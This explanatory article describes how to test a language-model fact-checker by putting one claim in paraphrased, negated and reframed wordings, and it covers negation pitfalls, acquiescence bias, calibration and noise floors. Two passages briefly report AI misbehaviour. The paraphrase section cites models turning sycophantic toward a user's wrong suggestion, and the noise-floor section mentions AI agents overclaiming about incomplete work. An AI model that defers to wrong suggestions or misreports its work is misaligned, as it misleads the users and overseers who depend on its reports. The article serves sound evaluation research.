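# Checking a fact-checking model by rewording and negating the claim

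## Why one claim is put to a model in several wordings

When someone asks a language model whether a claim is true, with or without giving it relevant documents, the model is acting as a *verifier*. Its answer is a *verdict*, which can be true, false, not enough evidence, or a probability. Verdicts are sometimes wrong, and a wrong verdict usually looks just like a right one. One way to check a verdict is to reword or negate the claim, ask the verifier again, and compare the answers. You can do this without knowing the correct answer. A claim and its negation cannot both be true, so a verifier that accepts both is wrong about at least one of them, even if nobody yet knows which.

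*Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) used a typical fact-checking setup. Mirza and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2023, to act as a professional fact-checker, gave them one statement at a time and allowed three replies: "true", "false" or "unclear". The models could not search the web. Such systems are attractive because they can check many claims. Human fact-checking organisations complete only about 110,000 checks a year, according to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models on 61,514 claims that professionals had already rated. The best model, GPT-4o, reached 73% accuracy and declined to classify 43% of the claims. According to Saju and colleagues, the practical difficulty is that a user has to know when to trust the model and when to call in a person.

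### One claim and its versions

One example is the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, which is about 370,000 kilometres away. Scientific American traces the claim back at least to a 1932 Ripley's Believe It or Not! cartoon. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) flatly rejects it and cites the Apollo 12 astronaut Alan Bean, who said that no man-made object is visible at that scale. A *version* is any wording of the claim that a tester gives the verifier, including the original.

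| Version | Wording | Answer that fits "false" on the original | Answer that fits "true" on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | false | true |
| Paraphrase | From the Moon, the unaided human eye can see the Great Wall of China. | false | true |
| Negation | The Great Wall of China is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | true | false |
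| Opposed framing | Is it false that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon? | yes | no |

A *paraphrase* is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. In doubtful cases, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) has its annotators ask whether any possible evidence could support one wording and not the other. By this test, "The Great Wall is visible from space" is not a paraphrase of "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon". Space includes low Earth orbit, which begins at most a few hundred kilometres up, and what an astronaut sees from there is not evidence about the view from the Moon. (NASA says the wall "generally isn't" visible from low orbit, at least without a lens.) If a verifier rejects the Moon claim and accepts the space claim, it may be wrong about the second, but the two verdicts are consistent.

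A *negation* is true exactly when the original is false. It is easy to confuse with a *contrary*, a statement that cannot be true together with the original, although both can be false. Rejecting both statements is therefore a contradiction only if one is the negation of the other. "No human-made structure is visible to the naked eye from the Moon" is a contrary of the Great Wall claim, since both would be false if the Wall were invisible but some larger structure were visible. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, give an everyday example: a person of average height can reasonably reject both "I am tall" and "I am short".

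The *opposed framing* keeps the claim unchanged but asks whether it is false, so the tester has to swap "yes" and "no" before comparing the answer with anything else.

A model can give the third verdict, "not enough evidence", on both a claim and its negation without contradicting itself. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model often has too little support for either a statement or its negation, for example when the statement concerns something absent from its training data. A prompt that permits only "true" and "false" forces the model to choose in such cases, which can produce contradictory verdicts. Mirza and colleagues found their models less accurate under that restriction than when they could also answer "unclear".

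### Two uses for the answers

Suppose the verifier returns "false" for the original claim, "false" for the paraphrase, "true" for the negation and "no" for the opposed framing. The first three answers imply that the original claim is false, and the fourth implies that it is true. The tester can combine the answers, by a vote or an average, and report "false", or treat the conflicting answer as a warning and have the claim checked again.

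Putting one claim to a verifier in several wordings lets a user combine the answers into one verdict, or treat disagreement among them as a warning that the verifier may be wrong. Combining helps if the errors that come with particular wordings partly cancel. The warning helps if the verifier tends to answer inconsistently on claims it gets wrong. If it returns "true" for both a claim and its negation, the vote is tied and gives no verdict, but the contradiction is a clear warning. Neither use helps when the verifier makes the same mistake in every wording.

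The mix of versions also affects the result. If a verifier accepts everything and is given the original claim, three paraphrases and one negation, four of the five votes will be "true" whatever the facts, once its answer to the negation is reversed. Using equal numbers of affirmative and negated versions removes that majority, which is why a claim is averaged with its negation.

### How a model comes to contradict itself

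A verifier normally handles each query separately, so when it is given the negation of a claim, it has no record of its answer to the original unless the operator has put both into one conversation. Ordinary training on text is also not designed to make separate answers agree. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) made this point about the models of their time in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*.

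The wording of a claim also affects the model's output. A language model computes its answer from the exact text it receives, so two sentences with the same meaning are different inputs. Elazar and colleagues plotted the internal representations of BERT, an early model that fills in a blank in a sentence, for sentences about countries and their capitals. The points clustered mostly by sentence pattern rather than by country. Trivial changes can also affect models that answer prompts. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, cite a 2024 result in which changing only separators and label styles moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

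Models commonly pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Mirza and colleagues therefore asked about each statement five times and took the most frequent verdict. With the randomness setting at zero, the repeated verdicts agreed closely. The disagreement that remains between identical prompts is the *noise floor*, and a tester has to know it before attributing differences in verdicts to wording.

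The last cause is a bias towards one answer. A verifier may tend to accept whatever statement the prompt contains, in which case it will accept both a claim and its negation.

### Acquiescence and reversed survey items

Survey researchers call the tendency to endorse an assertion regardless of its content *acquiescence*. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick has estimated the size of the effect in people at around 10%. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one proposed mechanism: readers first accept a statement in the course of understanding it and only then make the effort to reconsider it, so those who skip the second step agree with everything.

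Survey designers have long mixed positively and negatively worded items to deal with respondents who tend to agree with any statement. Elek and colleagues trace the practice to Rensis Likert, who advised that half of the items on a scale should express the opposite position, so that an honest respondent would agree with only half of them and habitual agreers could be identified.

Results from the practice are mixed. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, examined 700 patients' answers to a fatigue questionnaire in which ten of the twenty items were reversed ("I feel fit" against "I feel tired"). They found no evidence that the reversed items prevented biased answering, and some evidence that they added confusion. They argue that someone who agrees with both "tired" and "fit" has clearly made a mistake, but the two answers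 don't show how tired the person is, and acquiescence, inattention and confusion all produce the same pair. Likewise, a verifier that accepts both a claim and its negation may lean towards "true", or it may have failed to process the "not".

It is unclear whether language models tend to agree with statements as people do. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) reports that the GPT and GLM models it tested judged true claims correctly more often than false ones. It attributes the gap to true claims being more likely to appear in the training data, but a tendency to accept whatever statement they are shown would produce the same gap. The opposed framing, "Is this claim false?", could help separate the two explanations. If the models favour "yes", they should do better on the false claims under this framing, whereas if the training data explains the gap, it should not change.

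In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) ran a test of this kind with five models on legal texts, sending each request independently. The prompts offered two neutral labels ("valid" or "void"), asked a yes/no question, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with one of the labels. The models did not show a human-style tendency to agree. Braun concludes that in English they tend to answer "no", whatever that answer implies.

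However, the published counts suggest that the models may lean toward rejecting the statement rather than toward the word "no". GPT-4o rejected the statement 1,265 times out of 3,394 under neutral labels, 2,145 times in the yes/no form, where "no" rejects it, and 1,918 times under "Do you disagree?", where "yes" rejects it. Braun compares the "no" answers in both forms with the same neutral count, although "no" means accepting the statement in the second. When answers are counted by meaning, rejection went up in both forms, and the other four models show the same pattern. In German and Polish, Braun found no consistent direction.

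Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences that depend on words such as "probably" and "might". They found that most models favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic, and that the favoured answer varied by model. A tester therefore has to measure which way a given verifier leans rather than assume it leans towards acceptance.

### From ParaRel to fact-checking

Modern work on rewording began with the question of whether a language model can replace a database. Elazar and colleagues reasoned that a database returns the same fact however the user phrases the request, and they built ParaRel to test whether models do too. Specialists wrote and checked its 328 sentence patterns by hand. The patterns cover 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a programme's first broadcaster. The model fills the blank in "Homeland premiered on …" and again in "Homeland originally aired on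 …", choosing from a fixed list of candidates.

The consistency score is the share of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer. For *n* wordings there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If a model answers "Showtime" to three of four wordings and names another network for the fourth, three of the six pairs agree and the score is 50%. BERT-large scored 61.1% on average, even with the help of the candidate list.

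Answers can be compared by matching words when each is a single name. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, extended the measure to free text, where "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" should count as agreement. They used automatic methods, including a second language model, to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. A verifier with fixed verdicts does not need this step, because "true" and "false" can be compared directly.

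Research on negation developed separately. In 2020, papers by Ettinger and by Kassner and Schütze showed that BERT-era models tended to complete "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" in the same way. Hasan and colleagues recount that by 2023 researchers had also found GPT-3 insensitive to negation, though instruction training reduced the problem. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) defines the failure precisely as answering the original question correctly and then repeating that answer when the question is negated. For example, a model that names Spain as a neighbour of France should not name Spain again when asked for a country that does not border France.

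The phrasing of a claim often influences the verdicts of fact-checking models trained on FEVER, a collection of more than 185,000 claims based on Wikipedia, as Saju and colleagues note. Mirza and colleagues then measured how stable verdicts were, though by repeating one prompt, and *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* later examined rewritten scientific claims.

### Consistency, accuracy and calibration

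A verifier can be consistent, accurate or calibrated without being the other two. It is consistent if its verdicts agree with each other when they ought to, and accurate if its verdicts agree with the facts. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims are true, so about 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be true.

A model can be perfectly consistent without being accurate. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always returns the most common answer for a relation, and it scored 100% on consistency but 23.1% on accuracy. BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings shown in the paper. Training the smaller BERT only for agreement between wordings raised its consistency from 58.2% to 80.8% but lowered its accuracy from 45.6% to 16.9%. Similarly, a verifier that judges the Great Wall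 to be visible from the Moon in every version of the claim passes every consistency check.

A model can also get one wording right and others wrong. BERT-large correctly completed a sentence about the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw with "Amsterdam", but gave Madagascar and Luxembourg for two other wordings. A test that used only the first wording would have credited the model with knowing the fact.

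A verifier that is right about 80 claims in 100 but attaches a probability of 0.99 to every verdict is overconfident, so accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. Calibration doesn't guarantee consistency either. If 70 of 100 claims are true and a verifier gives each of them a probability of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated on those wordings. But if it also gives 0.7 to each of the 100 negations, only 30 of which are true, the probabilities of each claim and its negation add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

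## Writing paraphrases and negations that keep the meaning exact

Comparing verdicts only makes sense if the versions are logically related in the way the tester assumes. The tester should therefore settle what the claim refers to, write the paraphrases and the negation, and check every version before collecting any verdicts. A tester who checks later may look for faults only in the versions that produced a conflict.

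### Fixing the claim before rewording it

"Road deaths rose sharply last year" names no country, "last year" depends on when someone reads it, and "sharply" has no threshold. One paraphrase might refer to the number of deaths and another to deaths per inhabitant, so opposite verdicts could both be right. "Norway recorded more road deaths in 2024 than in 2023" makes this less likely. If the speaker meant a rise of at least 10%, the sentence should include that figure too. Every version then repeats the same country, years and quantity. If the source can be read two ways, it is safer to write a claim for each reading and test them separately.

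### Paraphrases

A paraphrase can change the word order and ordinary vocabulary, but it has to keep the claim's names, dates, figures and strength. Strength is easy to lose. In *FACTIFY-5WQA*, Rani, Tonmoy and colleagues (2023) used language models to reword claims from fact-checking datasets. One claim was that Moderna's lawsuits against Pfizer-BioNTech "show" that Covid-19 vaccines were in the works before the pandemic. In one of the printed paraphrases, the legal action only "implies" this, so someone could reasonably accept that paraphrase and reject the original. Another replaces "lawsuits" with "prosecution", which suggests a criminal case.

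Paraphrases should not add a speaker or a degree of confidence. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models 42,000 factual questions, with and without a suggested answer. When the prompt presented a wrong answer as something "we think", accuracy fell by 0.29, to 0.28. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert lowered accuracy by 0.16. Adding a speaker also changes the claim, since "Experts say that road deaths rose" can be true even if road deaths did not rise.

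### Ways to reverse a claim

The table reverses "Norway recorded more road deaths in 2024 than in 2023" in six ways.

| Method | Wording | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" | Norway did not record more road deaths in 2024 than in 2023. | negation |
| Prefix | It is not true that Norway recorded more road deaths in 2024 than in 2023. | negation |
| Antonym | Norway recorded fewer road deaths in 2024 than in 2023. | contrary: both are false if the numbers are equal |
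| Swapped entity | Sweden recorded more road deaths in 2024 than in 2023. | independent: both can be true and both can be false |
| Exhaustive alternative | Norway recorded the same number of road deaths in 2024 as in 2023, or fewer. | negation |
| Opposed framing | Is it false that Norway recorded more road deaths in 2024 than in 2023? | same claim, with "yes" and "no" swapped |

The exhaustive alternative to "deaths rose" is "deaths fell or stayed the same", since "deaths fell" alone leaves out the case in which nothing changed. This wording also avoids the word "not", which helps if the verifier tends to overlook it, but the writer has to be sure that the list covers every remaining possibility.

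Swapping the entity causes trouble even when only one entity can fit. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, and putting Sydney in its place makes it false, so the two verdicts should differ. But if the claim under test is "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a swap to Melbourne gives a second false claim. A verifier that correctly rejects both would then receive a mark for contradicting itself. The tester cannot avoid this by swapping only in true claims, because whether the claim is true is what the test is meant to find out. (Ghosh and colleagues used entity swaps to build a dataset for fact-checking models.)

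A word's form does not show whether it is the negation of another word or only a contrary. "Impossible" is the negation of "possible", but "unhappy" is only a contrary of "happy", since a person can be neither. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) collects 214 English expressions of negation, including prefixes and suffixes ("impossible", "careless"), single words ("not", "without") and phrases ("no longer"). *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) presents a benchmark that contrasts the standard negation of a sentence with contradictions, paraphrases and negations of only one part of it.

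Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, compared "not" with antonyms, using 239 policy statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Native speakers wrote two reversed versions of each statement, one with "not" and one "semantic opposite", usually made by changing the main verb or key adjective. Six students gave their own opinions on 50 of the statements and their variants. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means identical answers, 0 means chance and −1 means complete reversal. The students scored 0.90 on paraphrases, −0.69 on negations and −0.65 on opposites. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, scored about the same on paraphrases (0.89), but only −0.36 on negations and −0.34 on opposites.

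The students' scores fell well short of −1, and carelessness may not be the only reason. Someone who wants a budget unchanged can disagree with both raising and cutting it. Even when the statements use "should" and "should not", someone with no preference may agree with neither. Factual claims with fixed dates and quantities allow fewer such cases, so these scores probably understate how well people would do on them.

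### Equivalent negations can get different answers

A model may handle one negation much better than another that means the same thing. In 2026, Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and varied the negative wording. Accuracy across the models was 71.0% on "Is it true that…?" and 58.4% on "Is it false that…?". In otherwise identical questions, accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" but 33.6% with "not correct" and "not valid". For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching from the negative adjectives to "not" lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 17.5% and raised the share of "yes" answers from 23.5% to 84.5%.

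Hasan and colleagues point out that a question such as "Is it not correct that rates fell?" can sound like a request for agreement. In everyday English, "yes" would mean that rates did fall, but under the scoring key it means that the statement is not correct. Part of the drop may therefore come from a different reading of the question rather than faulty logic. Ambiguity may not explain everything, since "Is it not probable that…?" still reached 56.5%, and four small models did slightly better with "not". The questions were also short inference puzzles, which most models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the gap may be a different size in fact-checking.

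Either cause can produce contradictions that have little to do with the claim. It is safer to present the negation as a statement ("It is not true that…") and ask for "true" or "false" than to ask a negative question and interpret the "yes". For the opposed framing, "Is it false that…?" is clearer than "Is it not true that…?".

### Sentences that are hard to negate

Many faulty negations put "not" in the wrong place.

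| Claim | Negation | Tempting substitute | Why the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the patients improved. | Not all the patients improved. | None of the patients improved. | Both claim and substitute are false if three of five improved. |
| Some of the patients improved. | None of the patients improved. | Some of the patients did not improve. | Both are true if three of five improved. |
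| Rates will probably fall. | It is not probable that rates will fall. | Rates will probably not fall. | Both are false if "probably" means at least 60% and the chance is 50%. |
| Rates might fall. | It is not possible that rates will fall. | Rates might not fall. | Both are true while the outcome is open. |
| Ann and Bob both resigned. | At least one of Ann and Bob did not resign. | Neither Ann nor Bob resigned. | Both are false if only one resigned. |

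"All the patients did not improve" is worse than either alternative in the first row, because some readers take it to mean "none" and others "not all". A forecasting example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) avoids this ambiguity by changing a single word. The first question is whether "any person" who has spent over a year in cryopreservation will be revived or emulated before 1 January 2200, and the second replaces "any" with "no", so exactly one of the two outcomes must happen.

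"Not" can also affect only part of a sentence. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) gives the example "Not the first time that they pulled that off", in which "not" applies only to "the first time" and they did pull it off. A tester who checks for negations by searching for "not" would wrongly accept this sentence.

Conditionals mislead both people and models. Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023), in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs*, take "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam" and negate both halves to get "If I do not study hard, I will not pass the bar exam". In classical logic, the first sentence is false only if I study hard and fail, and the second only if I pass without studying hard. Both are true if I study hard and pass, so neither is the negation of the other. The negation of the first is "I will study hard and I will not pass". Everyday conditionals often mean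 more than the classical reading, for example that studying causes the pass, so a tester may do better to replace them with a plain statement about what happened.

Expressions of time can add content too. "Norway has never recorded more road deaths than in 2023" covers all of history, and "the garden is no longer open to the public" implies that it used to be open. Tan and Blanco give the example "John wasn't famous prior to his TV appearance", which suggests that he became famous because of it. A negation that uses "did not" and repeats the original dates adds less.

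Some claims take another claim for granted. "The minister stopped taking bribes in 2020" and "The minister did not stop taking bribes in 2020" both suggest that the minister had been taking them. If there were no bribes, a verifier could reasonably object to both sentences. It may instead answer as if the bribes were real, since Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps (2026), cited by Hasan and colleagues, found that language models tend to accept false assumptions of this kind. Splitting the claim solves the problem, because "The minister took bribes before 2020" and "The minister took bribes after 2020" each have an ordinary negation.

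### Plural claims that are neither true nor false

Suppose five patients took a drug and three improved. Neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" seems true. Linguists call this a *truth-value gap*. Adding "all" removes the gap, so "All the patients improved" is false and "Not all the patients improved" is true.

In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 scenarios of this kind. The models could answer "true", "false" or "neither". They were at least 96% accurate on "all" and "not all", but on average they answered "neither" to both plain sentences in only 5% of scenarios. Four of the models most often called both sentences false, in 51% to 63% of scenarios.

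A tester would record those pairs as contradictions. Yet in an earlier experiment that Nakshbandi and colleagues describe, 23 of 25 adults also rejected both sentences when they had only two answers to choose from. Calling both sentences false is therefore a poor sign of confusion, and allowing a third answer does not reliably prevent it. Stating the rule for plurals in the prompt helped one model, Yi-1.5, which recognised the gap in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%. But with the same rule, Llama 3.1 8B called both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%.

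A claim such as "the patients improved" is better rewritten with "all", "most" or a number before testing, depending on what the speaker meant. People often accept the original wording despite one or two exceptions, so "all" can turn a fair summary into a false claim.

### What each verdict implies about the original

Once the versions are final, the tester has to work out what each verdict on a version implies about the original claim. The table shows these implications, assuming the verdict on the version is right.

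| Verdict on the version | If the version is a paraphrase | If it is the negation | If it is a contrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false |
| false | false | true | nothing follows |
| not enough evidence | not enough evidence | not enough evidence | false or not enough evidence |
| probability *p* | *p* | 1 − *p* | at most 1 − *p* |

A verifier that gives 0.5 to "more road deaths" and 0.4 to "fewer road deaths" is consistent, because the remaining 0.1 can go to "the same number". The true negation of "more road deaths" is "the same number or fewer". If the verifier gives 0.4 to that, the two probabilities add up to only 0.9, so at least one of them must be wrong.

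When a claim is negated, the label "not enough evidence" stays the same. Likewise, in Rani and colleagues' dataset, "support" and "refute" swap and "neutral" stays. In the opposed framing, "no" can be read as "the claim is true" only if the verifier could also have answered "cannot tell". Without that option, "no" may just mean that nothing shows the claim to be false.

Negating a claim rated "half true" can produce one that is completely true. The rating often describes a compound claim with one true part and one false part. If Ann resigned and Bob did not, a fact-checker might rate "Ann and Bob both resigned" half true, but the claim is false and its negation is completely true. Rani and colleagues divide a claim into who, what, when, where and why, and check each part against evidence. A tester can split a compound claim in the same way and write a negation for each part.

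"Misleading" is harder still, because it depends on what readers infer from a sentence as well as what the sentence states. In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) apply the word to content that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. On that definition, a misleading claim is literally true, so its negation is false. Other fact-checkers may use the label for claims that also contain errors, in which case the label doesn't determine whether the negation is true. It is simpler to ask first whether the claim is literally true, compare those answers across versions, and ask separately whether it misleads.

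### Can a logically correct rewording mislead?

Chan and colleagues use their definition to criticise systems in which a language model translates a claim into formal logic and a program checks whether it follows from verified facts. Suppose the one verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. The system would approve the claim "Tariffs will go up 10% for France or for some other European countries", because it follows logically. But readers usually conclude from this claim that a rise for other countries is possible, which the verified fact doesn't support. The system would also approve "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%", which follows from the fact but suggests that they might not go up.

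If this is right, a tester cannot rely on logic alone to produce fair versions. Most of the examples would fail the test for a paraphrase anyway, because they are weaker than the original. The "or" sentence, for instance, would still be true if only Spain's tariffs rose. But stating the French rise twice, joined by "and", passes that test because it is true in exactly the same circumstances as stating it once, and readers would still take it to mean two rises. Exact negations have the same problem. "Not all the patients improved" is true if none of them did, though most readers will assume that some did. A verifier that calls it false when none improved may be judging what the sentence implies rather than what it states.

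If two sentences have the same truth conditions and the same usual implications, a verifier that accepts one and rejects the other has made a mistake. The tester should avoid repetition, an unnecessary "or" and double negatives, which can change what a sentence implies, and should tell the verifier to judge what the sentence literally states. "At least one patient did not improve" can replace "Not all the patients improved", though the replacement may also suggest that some did.

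Chan and colleagues go further, proposing that a language model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a claim, so that the system can check those too and lower the claim's score for each one that fails. They also warn that training models to follow formal logic strictly could make them worse at noticing such implications. Their position paper relies on constructed examples and earlier research on human reasoning, so it does not show how often real claims mislead in this way.

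### Checking the versions

Faulty paraphrases and negations can make a perfect verifier look inconsistent. Suppose a tester writes negations for 1,000 claims and 170 of them are not exact negations. If half of those 170 have the same truth value as the original claim, a verifier that judges every sentence correctly will produce 85 apparent contradictions, an inconsistency rate of 8.5%.

A 17% failure rate is realistic for negations that a program writes. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* reports on 126,756 questions negated by rule, by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical, had one clear meaning and negated the whole of the original. It rejected 17.13% of them. Of all the questions, 16.90% failed to negate the whole original, 5.07% lacked one clear meaning and 0.97% were ungrammatical,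 with some failing more than one check. "Never" accounted for 84% of the failures to negate the whole original, mostly because it added a meaning about time.

Three of the researchers judged a sample of 240 questions. All three agreed on scope in 77% of cases, and their majority verdict matched the model's in 85%. The researchers consider the model too strict about "never", so the true failure share may be lower. The disagreement among the human judges also suggests that testers should drop doubtful negations rather than argue over them.

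Automatic paraphrases fail at similar rates. Rani and colleagues first discarded rewordings that changed too few words. They then used a language model trained to recognise *entailment*, meaning that one sentence must be true if another is. It accepted 94.38% of the paraphrases generated by Pegasus, 88.16% of those from GPT-3 and 83.84% of those from T5, so about 6% to 16% failed. For a paraphrase, the entailment has to hold in both directions. "Norway recorded at least 10% more road deaths" entails "Norway recorded more road deaths", but not the reverse, so a check in only one direction could accept the weaker sentence as a paraphrase.

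A language model can check negations too. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used a second model call to reject pairs of forecasting questions if the conditions for answering one did not negate the conditions for the other. Models have not always been good at this. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 360 sentence pairs, half of them genuine negations, and it classified 78% correctly. About 18% of the pairs it accepted as negations were not, and it missed 27% of the genuine ones. Any checking model, however recent, could share the verifier's blind spots, so some human checking is still worthwhile.

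Ceron and colleagues had native speakers read 60 paraphrases of 20 statements, and the readers found no errors. Even if those 60 were a random, independent sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. For a handful of claims, a person can read every version and try to describe a situation in which the original and its supposed negation are both true or both false. If they find one, they should discard the pair.

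## Asking each version and measuring the disagreement

The tester gives each version to the verifier and compares the verdicts. Two verdicts may differ because of the wording, but also because the verifier had its earlier answer in context, a search returned different documents, or the output is partly random. How the tester runs the queries determines which of these explanations can be ruled out.

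### Running the queries

Each version should go into a new conversation, so that the verifier cannot make its second answer fit the first. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* both use a separate call for each wording. The precaution doesn't always matter. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text and accepts several questions in one request. Bundling ten related questions moved its answers by 0.0116 on average, about as much as repeating a request did (0.0118). A chat model that writes out one answer before starting the next may behave differently.

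Everything except the wording should stay the same, including the instructions, the permitted answers and the order of the evidence. Imel and Qi found that reordering the evidence could change the reported probability. The prompt template for Llama, one of their models, also inserts the current date, so they used the same date in every request. If a company hosts the model, it may install a new version during a test. Li and colleagues confirmed that all 3,360 of Jev's responses listed the same version number.

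The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model picks the most likely word, which makes answers more repeatable but can also exaggerate small effects of wording. For example, with ordinary sampling, a verifier might have a 55% chance of answering "true" to the original claim and a 45% chance on a paraphrase. Single answers to the two wordings would then differ 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for two answers to the same wording. At temperature zero, the same verifier would answer "true" to the original and "false" to the paraphrase, which looks like a complete reversal.

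*GYROval* (2026) cites Miller's related warning that lowering the temperature may turn variation between repeated answers into variation between questions, which repetition cannot average out. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero. It is usually best to test a verifier at the temperature its users will have.

The tester also has to choose between labels and probabilities. Labels are easy to compare, but a probability of 0.51 gets the same label as 0.99 and the opposite label from 0.49. To get a probability, the tester can ask the verifier to state one or read the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as its next word. The two methods can give different results for the same model. When Li and colleagues put 480 pairs of a statement and its negation to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, its next-word probabilities favoured "no" on both statements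 in 196 pairs and "yes" on both in 4. Its stated probabilities favoured "yes" on both in 47 pairs and "no" on both in 10. A tester should therefore report the method used and use it for every version.

Stated probabilities also tend to cluster. In the same experiment, 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of Qwen's stated answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that confidence stuck near its extremes can look consistent without being informative. A verifier that answers 1.0 to every claim passes every paraphrase test but fails when the tester includes a negation.

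The right number of wordings depends on the purpose of the test. If a verifier gives its usual verdict on four wordings out of five, it will give that verdict on all three wordings in a test about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the tester will see no conflict. With ten wordings, the chance of seeing no conflict falls to 11%. Using ten may be justified for a decision about a single important claim. To estimate how often a verifier contradicts itself in general, it is better to use the same number of calls to test more claims. Even two affirmative and two negated wordings, each asked five times, require 20 calls per claim.

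### Repeating the identical wording

Some of those calls have to repeat the same text, because a verifier can give different answers to identical requests, even at temperature zero. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds each intermediate result, a different order can give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this small difference can change which word the model chooses when the two leading candidates have nearly equal scores. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), fixing the random seed does not help, because the variation comes from the batch, not the random draw.

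*GYROval* recounts that Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. Once the server's calculations no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. A one-word verdict has fewer chances to differ between runs, but if the verifier reasons at length first, an early difference can lead to larger ones.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides the measurement of this noise floor closest to fact-checking. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had been honest about work they left incomplete. The model judged each of 774 cases eight times and returned the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them. A single verdict matched the most common one for its case 97.7% of the time, so two verdicts on the same case would disagree up to about 4.6% of the time, since either can be the exception.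 With such a verifier, 5% disagreement between paraphrases would be little evidence that the rewording changed the verdicts.

Rewording a prompt often changes a model's output far more than repeating it does. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three model services on choosing and calling software tools at temperature zero. Repeating the same prompt changed the result at least once on only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks, while rewording it without changing its meaning produced 11 to 58 times more variation. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found a similar gap in models that score a robot's progress from images, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between repeated calls and 0.52 between paraphrases. Neither experiment involved claims, so neither provides a noise floor for a fact-checker.

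A floor measured on one verifier can't be used for another either. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. Variation between runs also differs by item. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, asked repeatedly which of two responses was better, had flip rates from 0% on some questions to 46% on another. A likely reason is that the probabilities models assign to words hardly vary between runs when they are near 0 or 1 but vary noticeably between 0.2 and 0.8, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports. Repeating a few easy claims would therefore underestimate the floor.

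For true/false verdicts there is a simple correction. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that the verifier answers "true" to two paraphrases. Let *D* be the chance that one answer to each will differ, and let *N* be the chance that two answers to the same wording will differ, averaged over the two wordings. Then

*D* − *N* = (*a* − *b*)²

In the earlier example, 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01, which is the square of the 10-point difference between 55% and 45%. The tester has to repeat both wordings because one may produce more random variation than the other.

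With several paraphrases, the tester can compare variances instead. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) subtracts the variance that sampling alone should produce. If each paraphrase receives *m* answers, *s*² is the variance of the shares of "true" across paraphrases, and *r* is their average, then

variance due to wording = *s*² − *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*, or zero if this is negative.

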